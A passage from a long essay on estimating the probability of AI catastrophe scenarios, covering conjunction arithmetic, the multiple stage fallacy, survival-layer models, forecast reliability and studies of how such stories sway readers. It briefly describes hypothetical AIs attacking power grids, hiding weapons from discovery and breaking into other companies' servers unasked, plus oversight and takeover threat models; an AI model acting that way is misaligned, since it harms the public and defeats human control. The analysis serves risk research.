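We mostly hear about the forecasts that did well. *2025 in AI predictions* collects many others that most people have forgotten. One person expected a model to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test, by the end of the year, but the best model scored about 37%. Another expected a small model to match GPT-4 within six months while learning continuously. If 100 people had each written a scenario in 2021, and each scenario had a 5% chance of looking brilliant by luck, we should expect about five to look brilliant.

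This objection has limited force against *What 2026 looks like*, because very few people wrote anything so detailed. Somebody could test it by grading every dated story from the 2021 workshop where Kokotajlo began his essay. It has even less force against *AI 2027*, which was famous before most of its dates arrived. For the end of 2026, the scenario has the leading company earning $55 billion a year and worth $2.5 trillion, with AI making its software research 1.9 times as fast. People will remember those numbers whether or not they come true. But Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that even complete results for 2026 will let anyone say with high confidence whether the story's takeoff will begin in 2027.

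## How likely is a chain of steps?

Nobody can yet check the catastrophe at the end of *AI 2027* or the physics story against events, so we have to estimate its probability from the steps that lead to it. For six steps, we multiply:

P(story) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

Suppose a story has six steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a chance of 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

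| Chance of each step | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

If one person gives each step of a six-step story a 60% chance and another gives each step 80%, they might argue about any single step without feeling far apart. But the second person thinks the whole story is more than five times as likely as the first does.

### One route and many routes

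A general danger can be likely even if every story about it is unlikely. If there are n independent routes to a catastrophe, each with probability p, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each route to catastrophe has about a 1.6% chance of happening, and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 7.6% with five routes and 27% with twenty. So Steinhardt can call each of his stories unlikely as written and still take the general danger seriously.

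The formula works only if the routes are independent. If twenty stories would either all come true or all fail, the chance that at least one comes true is still 1.6%. Two stories that differ only in whether the hacked company is a cloud provider or a bank describe nearly the same route.

Real routes usually share some steps. Suppose every route first needs somebody to build a capable enough model and then needs its developers to fail to make it safe, and each route also has four steps of its own. If every step has a 50% chance, five routes give:

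0.5² × (1 − (1 − 0.5⁴)⁵) ≈ 6.9%

With twenty routes, the total probability is 18%. Adding more routes cannot raise it above 25%, the chance that both shared steps happen. All four of Steinhardt's stories require a system at least as capable as GPT2030++, so doubt that such a system will exist is a reason to lower all four probabilities.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a small version of this structure, with two routes to extinction or permanent disempowerment:

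p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

On both routes, transformative AI arrives (p₁) and takes over (p₂). On the first route, the AI is badly aligned (p₃). On the second, it is aligned (1 − p₃), but people can't correct it (p₄). If each of the four probabilities is 50%, the first route has a 12.5% chance and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%.

Whether a story's low probability should reassure us depends on how many other routes to catastrophe there are, how likely they are, and how much they have in common. We can't learn this from one story or from counting the stories people happen to have written.

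### Stories that seem more likely than their endings

Adding a detail to a story can only lower its probability, but people often judge the more detailed story more likely. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. Under the conjunction rule, the second event can't be more probable than the first. But the average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high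 answers from dominating.)

Other questions produced smaller effects in the same direction. The flood question went to 245 Canadian students instead of the forecasters.

| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Break in US–Soviet relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in American oil consumption (cause: dramatic price rise) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
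| Flood that drowns more than 1,000 people in North America (cause: Californian earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

A causal link between two events seems to make people more likely to judge both together as more probable than one alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, 58% of students untrained in statistics chose the second. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% made the equivalent mistake.

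Adding a motive to an event can make it seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. Students who read about a man under police investigation ranked "killed one of his employees" as less likely, on average, than "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police". Tversky and Kahneman found that this happens most when the motive is plausible but doesn't readily come to mind. Steinhardt's vignettes supply many such motives. Few people would think of a chatbot attacking a power grid, but the attack sounds more plausible once they learn that the chatbot's goal is to keep collecting physics facts.

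The Istanbul result doesn't show that stories make people overestimate danger. Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual broke the conjunction rule. The two averages can't both be right, but either could be the wrong one. The story may have inflated the second group's estimate, or the first group's estimate may have been too low because they hadn't thought of Poland.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests makes the second possibility more believable. They asked students how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and the median answer was 13.4. Other students estimated how many would have "n" as their sixth letter, and the median was 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in that place. Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of. A vignette may similarly help readers think of a route to catastrophe they had left out of their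 estimate.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warn that they can be "highly misleading" as the main tool for judging probability. One reason is that a plan made of likely steps is easier to picture than the many unlikely ways it could fail. This applies to an AI's plans too. In scenario 2, readers follow the company's AI through each stage of its robot business, but never have to imagine the many people who might discover the weapon, such as an engineer who opens up a robot.

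### What people mean by "probable"

Some psychologists doubt that these experiments reveal a reasoning error. The most famous experiment describes Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that this can be a sensible answer to a different question. In everyday language, "probable" can also mean plausible or believable. People expect a speaker to give them relevant information, and the description of Linda would be nearly irrelevant if the question were purely mathematical. So they may reasonably assume the experimenter wants to know which answer fits her better.

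To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them broke the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't speak German well. They produced 39 explanations, of which seven (18%) were mathematical. Of the 15 students who had broken the rule, 12 gave no mathematical explanation.

This is a small study, and the students explained the word after answering, so some may have been describing an answer they had already given. Misreading the word also explains the Linda result better than the forecasters' answers, because the forecasters had to choose from a scale of percentages, and "percentage" is hard to misread as "plausibility". When Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage had had heart attacks and were over 55,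 65% still gave the higher figure for the second group.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* suggests another misreading, that people may be estimating how likely a break in relations would be if the Soviet Union had already invaded Poland. But 0.47% would be a strangely low answer to that question, since an invasion would surely make a break much more likely. Tversky and Kahneman give a weaker version, in which people read the question correctly but start from the conditional probability and don't adjust far enough.

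For AI scenarios, the dispute over wording matters most when people don't give numbers. A reader who calls *AI 2027* "quite probable" may only be praising how naturally one event follows from another, and might still put the chance of those events at 1%.

### Does practice with scenarios help?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' forecasts of political and economic events. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. Working through scenarios led some experts to give probabilities that added up to more than one. In its summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, the investment research site CXO Advisory lists this confusion as the danger of open-mindedness, though open-minded experts were otherwise the better forecasters.

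Suppose an expert starts with 40%, 40% and 20% for the three outcomes. She writes a story for each, finds them all more believable than before, and moves to 50%, 45% and 30%. These add up to 125%, so at least one has to come down. Dividing each by 1.25 gives 40%, 36% and 24%, which is close to where she began. Someone who reads only stories about AI catastrophes never has to make this correction, because they read no story that makes a good outcome seem more likely too.

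Later evidence is more favorable to scenarios. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment within a contest sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence. In the first year, they randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training, with each kind of training taking about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. Probability training taught them to consider how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

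Mellers and colleagues scored the forecasts with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, on which somebody who always says 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. These are the first-year averages for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
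| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all the forecasters, those given scenario training were more accurate than those given no training, and those given probability training were more accurate still. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second was less clear-cut (p = 0.026). The researchers kept only probability training for the second year, when it again improved accuracy.

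The result doesn't contradict Tetlock's. The scenario course warned people not to give competing outcomes probabilities that added up to more than one, which was the mistake his experts had made. The forecasters also built several futures of their own, rather than reading one vivid future written by somebody else. Their questions stayed open for about three months on average, and we don't know whether the same training would help with a question about 2035. The more successful course also relied on past cases, and there are no past cases of an AI takeover.

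### Two warnings that pull in opposite directions

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky says the forecasters in the Istanbul experiment needed to be suspicious of the word "and", because they couldn't compare the two versions. He adds that thinking of possible reasons for the two countries to suspend relations might also have helped them. He thinks people should treat every added detail as a burden and ask, "How do we know this detail?" If somebody describes a nanotechnology arms race that starts when China breaks a treaty, we should ask how they know it will be China.

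He suggests adding up absurdity in bits, where each bit halves the probability. A claim with a 50% chance has one bit of absurdity, and a claim with a 1 in 16 chance has four. If the two claims are independent, together they have five bits, or a 1 in 32 chance of both being true. Our six-step story has six bits, or a 1 in 64 chance, which is 1.6% again.

Another commenter replied that most people who tell detailed stories about the future mean only that something like the story will happen. *Frankenstein* had no chance of coming true as written, but it made the danger of reckless experiments vivid. The commenter also accepted that some readers will take the details as predictions.

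This reply is fair, but it means we have to decide which details the claim needs. The physics agent could just as well collect facts about chemistry, so its focus on physics shouldn't lower our estimate of the danger. It does need enough computers to run thousands of copies, or something equally useful, and that requirement should lower it. We should multiply the probabilities of only the steps that the catastrophe requires.

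Later, Yudkowsky warned against the opposite mistake. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and treated his success as very unlikely. Trump won the nomination. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* lists three problems with this kind of argument:

1. People don't change their later estimates enough to reflect the earlier stages having happened.
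2. They overlook other ways to reach a stage, so some of the listed events may not be necessary.
3. They prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look impossible.

The first problem can be surprisingly large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that safety training is weak. If it is weak, each of our six steps has a 90% chance. If it is strong, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, every step looks like a coin toss, since 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. Multiplying six of these gives 1.6%, but the correct answer is:

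0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 26.6%

That is 17 times as high. The first step has a 50% chance, but if it happens, safety training is probably weak, so the second step has an 82% chance. If the second step happens too, the third has an 89% chance. Assigning 50% to every step ignores what the earlier steps reveal about the later ones.

Tetlock's experts updated their beliefs too little even when surprising events really happened. Open-minded experts moved their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and experts committed to one big idea by only 19%, as Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. People probably update even less when they only imagine that a surprising step has happened.

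Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that this kind of argument may sound more convincing to people who have read about the conjunction fallacy. They have learned to distrust long stories, so a very small product of probabilities seems careful to them.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way, and said in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that he never had. The worst example he gave was a page by Jeff Kaufman that split the success of cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) into many stages. Kaufman agreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that people can misuse the method.

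Yudkowsky's advice not to multiply goes too far. Multiplying is correct if every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and someone who refuses to multiply still needs another way to estimate the probability. The three problems he identifies are better used as a checklist. We can ask whether the story could skip a step, and what we would believe about the world if the earlier steps had all happened.

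*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* explains the reverse error, in which an author who wants a catastrophe to look likely lists many routes to it instead of many steps. Suppose there are twenty independent routes, each with a true probability of 0.1%, for a total of about 2%. A reader who feels silly writing a number as small as 0.1% might put down 2% for each route, which raises the total to 33%. Hanania's ten reasons why AI might not destroy us have the same weakness.

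### Are the numbers worth anything?

Everything so far assumes that people can put a sensible probability on each step. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say there are only three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic:

- **From past cases.** A car insurer can look at thousands of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar cases.
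- **From a theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have a physical model and have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has such a model for AI, where the result depends on technology and politics.
- **From judgement.** The forecaster makes an informed guess and asks people to trust it.

The guesses vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and people with excellent forecasting records gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the skilled forecasters said practically zero. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating "P(doom)", the popular name for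 this kind of estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good forecasting record can't show who is right about very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion under the Brier rule. So even if Steinhardt had an excellent record on ordinary questions, we couldn't use it to tell whether his 3% should have been 0.03%. The objection matters less for somebody who says 50%, because a tendency to give 50% to less likely events would show up fairly quickly on ordinary questions.

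They suspect that most estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster who says 0% also gets an unlimited penalty if the event happens, so it is safer to guess high. These are good reasons for suspicion, but estimates can also be too low. Someone who has never thought about how a catastrophe could happen may leave most of the routes to it out of her estimate, as the forecasters in Istanbul may have left out Poland.

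Their conclusion is narrower than their title might suggest. They object to governments imposing burdensome rules, such as limits on openly available models, based on numbers that nobody can justify to the people affected, but not to forecasting as research or for private decisions. However, a government that ignores the numbers still has to decide what to do, and deciding to do nothing also depends on a guess about the risk.

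Splitting a catastrophe into steps replaces one guess with six, but some of the six can be based on evidence. A few years ago, whether AI agents would break into another company's servers without anyone asking them to was a matter of opinion. After the attack on Hugging Face, 50% seems too low for that step when agents run under similar conditions. If evidence raises two of the six steps from 50% to nearly 100%, the story's probability rises from 1.6% to about 6%. We have the least evidence about the remaining steps, such as defeating the human response, so most of the uncertainty is still at the end of the chain.

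### Counting the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the calculation around. Instead of asking what has to happen for AI to destroy humanity, they ask what has to happen for humanity to survive, and give four answers:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too difficult, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
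- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** some systems want to destroy us, but we can reliably detect them and switch them off.

They think of these as four layers of protection, with disaster only if all of them fail:

P(doom) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given 1 and 2 failed) × P(4 fails, given 1 to 3 failed)

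If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, this gives about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, it gives 66%.

Cappelen and colleagues think this shifts the burden of proof. A story in which every country agrees to a ban, despite the rewards for breaking it, is speculative, although people more naturally say this of stories about destruction. They raise a separate difficulty for each layer. Large amounts of talent and money are going into AI, which counts against a technical plateau. AI systems may compete with people for scarce resources, which counts against alignment. Oversight relies on imperfect tools such as human supervisors and off switches, whose small risks add up. For example, a 0.1% chance of disaster every year gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a thousand years.

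That last difficulty depends on their time frame of a few thousand years. They also count as doom any future in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices. A figure calculated this way can't be compared with an estimate of extinction by 2100.

They also conclude that ruling out any significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. Whether that is true depends on what counts as significant. To get P(doom) below 1%, each layer would need about a 68% chance of working after the earlier ones had failed, which is optimistic but defensible. Getting below 0.1% requires about 82% for each layer, which is harder to defend when the layer is an international ban.

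The calculation is a chain of steps, so Yudkowsky's warning also applies here. Someone who gives every layer a middling chance of failing gets a fairly low P(doom) whatever the evidence, and could make it lower by inventing a fifth layer. The layers also affect one another, and success in one can weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a vignette of their own, in which a safety technology stops a powerful AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans the research, and a few years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

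In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a published reply, Leonard Dung praises the method but thinks it can overestimate the danger by missing ways to survive. His main example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some hostile to people, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a kind of oversight. Dung thinks the label doesn't help, because someone estimating the chance of oversight with lie detectors and off switches in mind will probably leave out the rival systems. An extra category for "any other way to survive" doesn't help either, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

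Stories of destruction have the opposite weakness, because adding up the probabilities of the ones we have thought of leaves out the rest. Dung therefore proposes using both methods. The survival stories give an upper limit for P(doom) and the destruction stories a lower one. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

This would make vignettes useful, because each new story would raise the lower limit a little. But the limits hold only if people judge the listed stories correctly. If readers give a detailed story a 5% chance when 0.5% is right, the lower limit can end up well above the true probability. Steinhardt's 3% to 20% can't be added directly either, because it measures whether something like each scenario is possible, and his stories overlap.

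### Separate writers and estimators

Kokotajlo's team both wrote *AI 2027* and forecast how likely its events were. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes assigning these tasks to different people. One group would write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, who price risk for a living, would independently estimate how likely each one was and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the process would repeat.

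Their model divides catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that have happened. An analyst who looks only at the past counts just the last group. Writing stories moves events from the first group to the second, where underwriters can estimate them. The simplest version of the arithmetic adds up the losses from every event over a period of time t:

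X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If underwriters expected a certain kind of cyberattack once every 50 years, with an average loss of $20 billion, they would put the expected loss at $400 million a year. (These figures are invented.)

American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to imagine that a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT had spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. The programme specified the street corner and the wind, and asked the insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

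In this precedent, the insurers had to estimate only the damage if the bomb went off, but Carpenter and colleagues also want an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Damage is easier to estimate because a company can look up which buildings it insures in Atlanta. For the chance of an AI catastrophe, underwriters would face the same lack of past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Insurance is even less suited to human extinction, because no insurers or claimants would survive.

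Separating the writer from the underwriter could still help, because an underwriter who has just received a story hasn't spent months imagining it. But the Istanbul forecasters hadn't written the story about Poland either, and its detail still seems to have affected them. Carpenter and colleagues want narratives rich in causes, the kind of detail that raised probability estimates in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments.

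The underwriters could check for this by copying the Istanbul design. One group would estimate the probability of the full story, and the other would estimate the probability of its outcome alone, such as a month-long failure of the power grid for any reason. If the story got the higher probability, at least one group's estimate must be wrong. The second group could then read the story and say whether they had already thought of that route. If most hadn't, their original estimate was probably too low. If most had, the first group had probably paid too much attention to the details.

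## What catastrophe narratives do to readers' opinions

A story made an outcome seem more likely to the forecasters in Istanbul. Several researchers have since tested how accounts of AI catastrophe affect readers. Their results are easy to misread because the studies measure three different things: how worried people are, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and what they want governments to do about it.

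A story can change how afraid readers are, how likely they think a catastrophe is, or which policies they support without changing the other two. Someone who watches a film about a plane crash may be nervous on her next flight without thinking that crashes have become more common or wanting new rules for airlines. Someone else may decide that an AI catastrophe is likely but that no law could prevent it. Evidence that a story frightened its readers therefore doesn't show that it changed their estimate of the risk or the policies they support.

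### Concern

Scott Alexander had about 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth dates. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports that concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and that about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The four AI essays ranged from a list of questions and answers to a piece that some readers found dry and academic, but their effects didn't differ significantly.

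Most of these people already knew the subject fairly well and liked Alexander's writing. One commenter suggested that some were being polite, since they could tell what Alexander wanted them to believe. About a third didn't return for the second survey. Still, few of the later experiments checked whether their effects lasted.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a small group of Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. The 97 people who passed a reading test came away with a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

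These results are Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the catastrophe stories. The evidence favoured no change on whether AI would replace human workers.

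Hou and colleagues included this packet only to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, so they compared the same people before and after. The safety-testing questions also differed between the two surveys, which may explain some of the drop in confidence. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

### Estimated probability

Fewer researchers have asked readers to estimate a probability. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again.

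In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. Estimates averaged 24% overall, and the average rose by only about 1.3%. In the first poll, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate and seven raised it.

One of the eleven arguments was a control, presented as an explanation of why AI might threaten humanity but containing only the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was the third worst at raising people's estimates, yet they rated it the third most compelling. We should therefore be careful with any study that asks people how convincing they found a text, because they may call an argument compelling even when it is irrelevant to the conclusion.

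The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included estimates from experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, and one reader of the results suggested that this figure had lowered people's answers. This is plausible because the median estimate was 11%, so most people had probably started with a higher estimate than these experts.

A frightening story may also make people more hopeful about cooperation. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot with 42 members of a LessWrong Telegram channel. About half first imagined being an American president whose advisers wanted to attack China over an AI breakthrough. This group then put the chance of a robust joint pause in AI development within the next 100 years at 19%, compared with 13% in the other group. Their estimates for three other kinds of cooperation were also higher, by 5 to 9 percentage points.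 The sample is far too small to rely on, but perhaps people who picture a crisis also picture governments trying to prevent it.

A survey at a Harvard book event in March 2026 showed a much larger change. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

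The survey offered only seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of neighbouring ones. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

This design is weak. It had no control group, and one of the paper's two authors was the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI killing everyone. About half of the roughly 180 people there are missing from the matched results, and those who found the talk silly may have skipped the second survey. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even though the survey was anonymous.

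Kestin and Soares calculate that a tendency to move up fits the data 3,734 times better than an equal chance of moving up or down. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation doesn't help us tell whether good arguments or social pressure caused the shift.

In the survey, newcomers to the topic also raised their estimates most often. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about it, 60% did, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so someone surprised by the talk might have concluded that she hadn't known much before it.

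### Support for policy

Authors often give their stories early dates. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an early date makes readers want action, using 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that AI able to replace people in many jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group got no date.

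Only the 2060 version significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because it seemed more believable. None of the dates did much to change when people expected job losses or how much they supported retraining or a universal basic income. Losing a job is a much smaller harm than a catastrophe, and people may find early dates easier to believe now than in 2024. But the result gives writers little reason to set a disaster earlier just to make readers act.

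Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, ran two experiments that measured separately how close a risk felt to people's own lives and which policies they supported. One group used an AI system to write a story about how a policy failure would affect them personally. A second group read a fixed vignette on the same subject, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding, and the other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

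The differences below are in standard deviations. The last row is the second row minus the first, which estimates the effect of the fixed vignette alone.

| Comparison | Closeness: science | Closeness: satellites | Policy: science | Policy: satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal story vs fixed vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Personal story vs unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |
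| Fixed vignette vs unrelated writing | 0.44 | 0.52 | −0.06 | 0.13 |

The fixed vignettes made both risks feel closer by about half a standard deviation, but their readers had much the same policy views as people who had written about celebrities. The satellite vignette, which described how a hypothetical attack would disrupt daily life, is more like a catastrophe story than the science vignette, which was about a girl whose cancer was cured.

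The personal stories changed policy views about satellites more than views about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this may be because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If they are right, stories about AI may change fewer people's policy views as the subject becomes more familiar.

Participants also disagreed about the value of specific details. In the science experiment, the story's 14-month wait for a specialist was among the things people most often praised and most often complained about. In the satellite experiment, 29 of 78 substantive complaints were about implausibility, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The satellite stories still had the larger effect on policy views, so readers may move towards a story's politics even when many of them doubt its details.

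Getting people to act may be even harder. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested emotional, personalised letters about climate change on American parents. The letters increased empathic engagement, but the study found no consistent evidence that they changed behaviour.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages about AI would make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, 1,063 Americans picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall.

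The ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues is useful to a campaigner who has room for one slogan. But a theme can rank last and still make people more willing to act. The study didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed or whether anyone signed a petition.

They say the result was poor because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to dangers outside their experience. They think underestimating exponential growth makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to the public. The message test can't confirm this because it included no scenarios and didn't separate the three explanations. A reader who dismisses one sentence about extinction might still take a long story seriously.

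### Do the stories distract from present harms?

Bareis and colleagues, like other critics, worry that dramatic plots distract politicians from the problems AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". This worry is about how people divide their attention, so it could be correct even if the stories never persuade anyone that extinction is likely.

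The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions on one topic, either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would all sound alike.

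The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 but was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

For the capability question, respondents rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A person could therefore give a higher rating because she thought AI was more powerful, even if she didn't think it was more likely to do harm. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question might combine different things, and in the later experiments they also asked about likelihood and impact separately.

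The results for present harms were mixed. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a nonsignificant difference of 0.11 points in the other direction. People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw.

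Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Their results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about biased algorithms or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about politicians, because a voter can rate both AI catastrophe and these present harms as serious, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. Researchers would learn more about how politicians choose from committee agendas and research budgets than from survey ratings.

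### Is it the story or the argument?

None of these experiments fully separates the effect of telling a story from the effect of the argument in it, because none compares a vignette with a plain argument that makes the same claims from the same evidence.

Tabi Ward came closest to testing this in a study described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. Her team wrote short accounts of AI risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each account had two versions, one about a single victim and one that described the scale of the problem with statistics. The team measured the concern of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia before and after each person read one version.

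Every account raised concern, and the single-victim versions raised it slightly more, by 0.06 points (p = 0.016). Readers also found the single-victim versions more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the difference in concern. But the team didn't vary vividness separately, so something else about those versions may have increased both vividness and concern.

The two versions also contained different information, since one described a person and the other described how widespread the problem was. Most catastrophe vignettes don't have an individual victim. Steinhardt's physics story mentions power grids, drones and political leaders, but no person whom readers get to know. The most compelling account in Ward's study, and the only one set in a hypothetical future, was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed.

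In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested a longer and more dramatic text on AI experts. Field randomly assigned each expert an excerpt from one of four works. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid near-future scenario. The others were an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy and, as a baseline, a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk.

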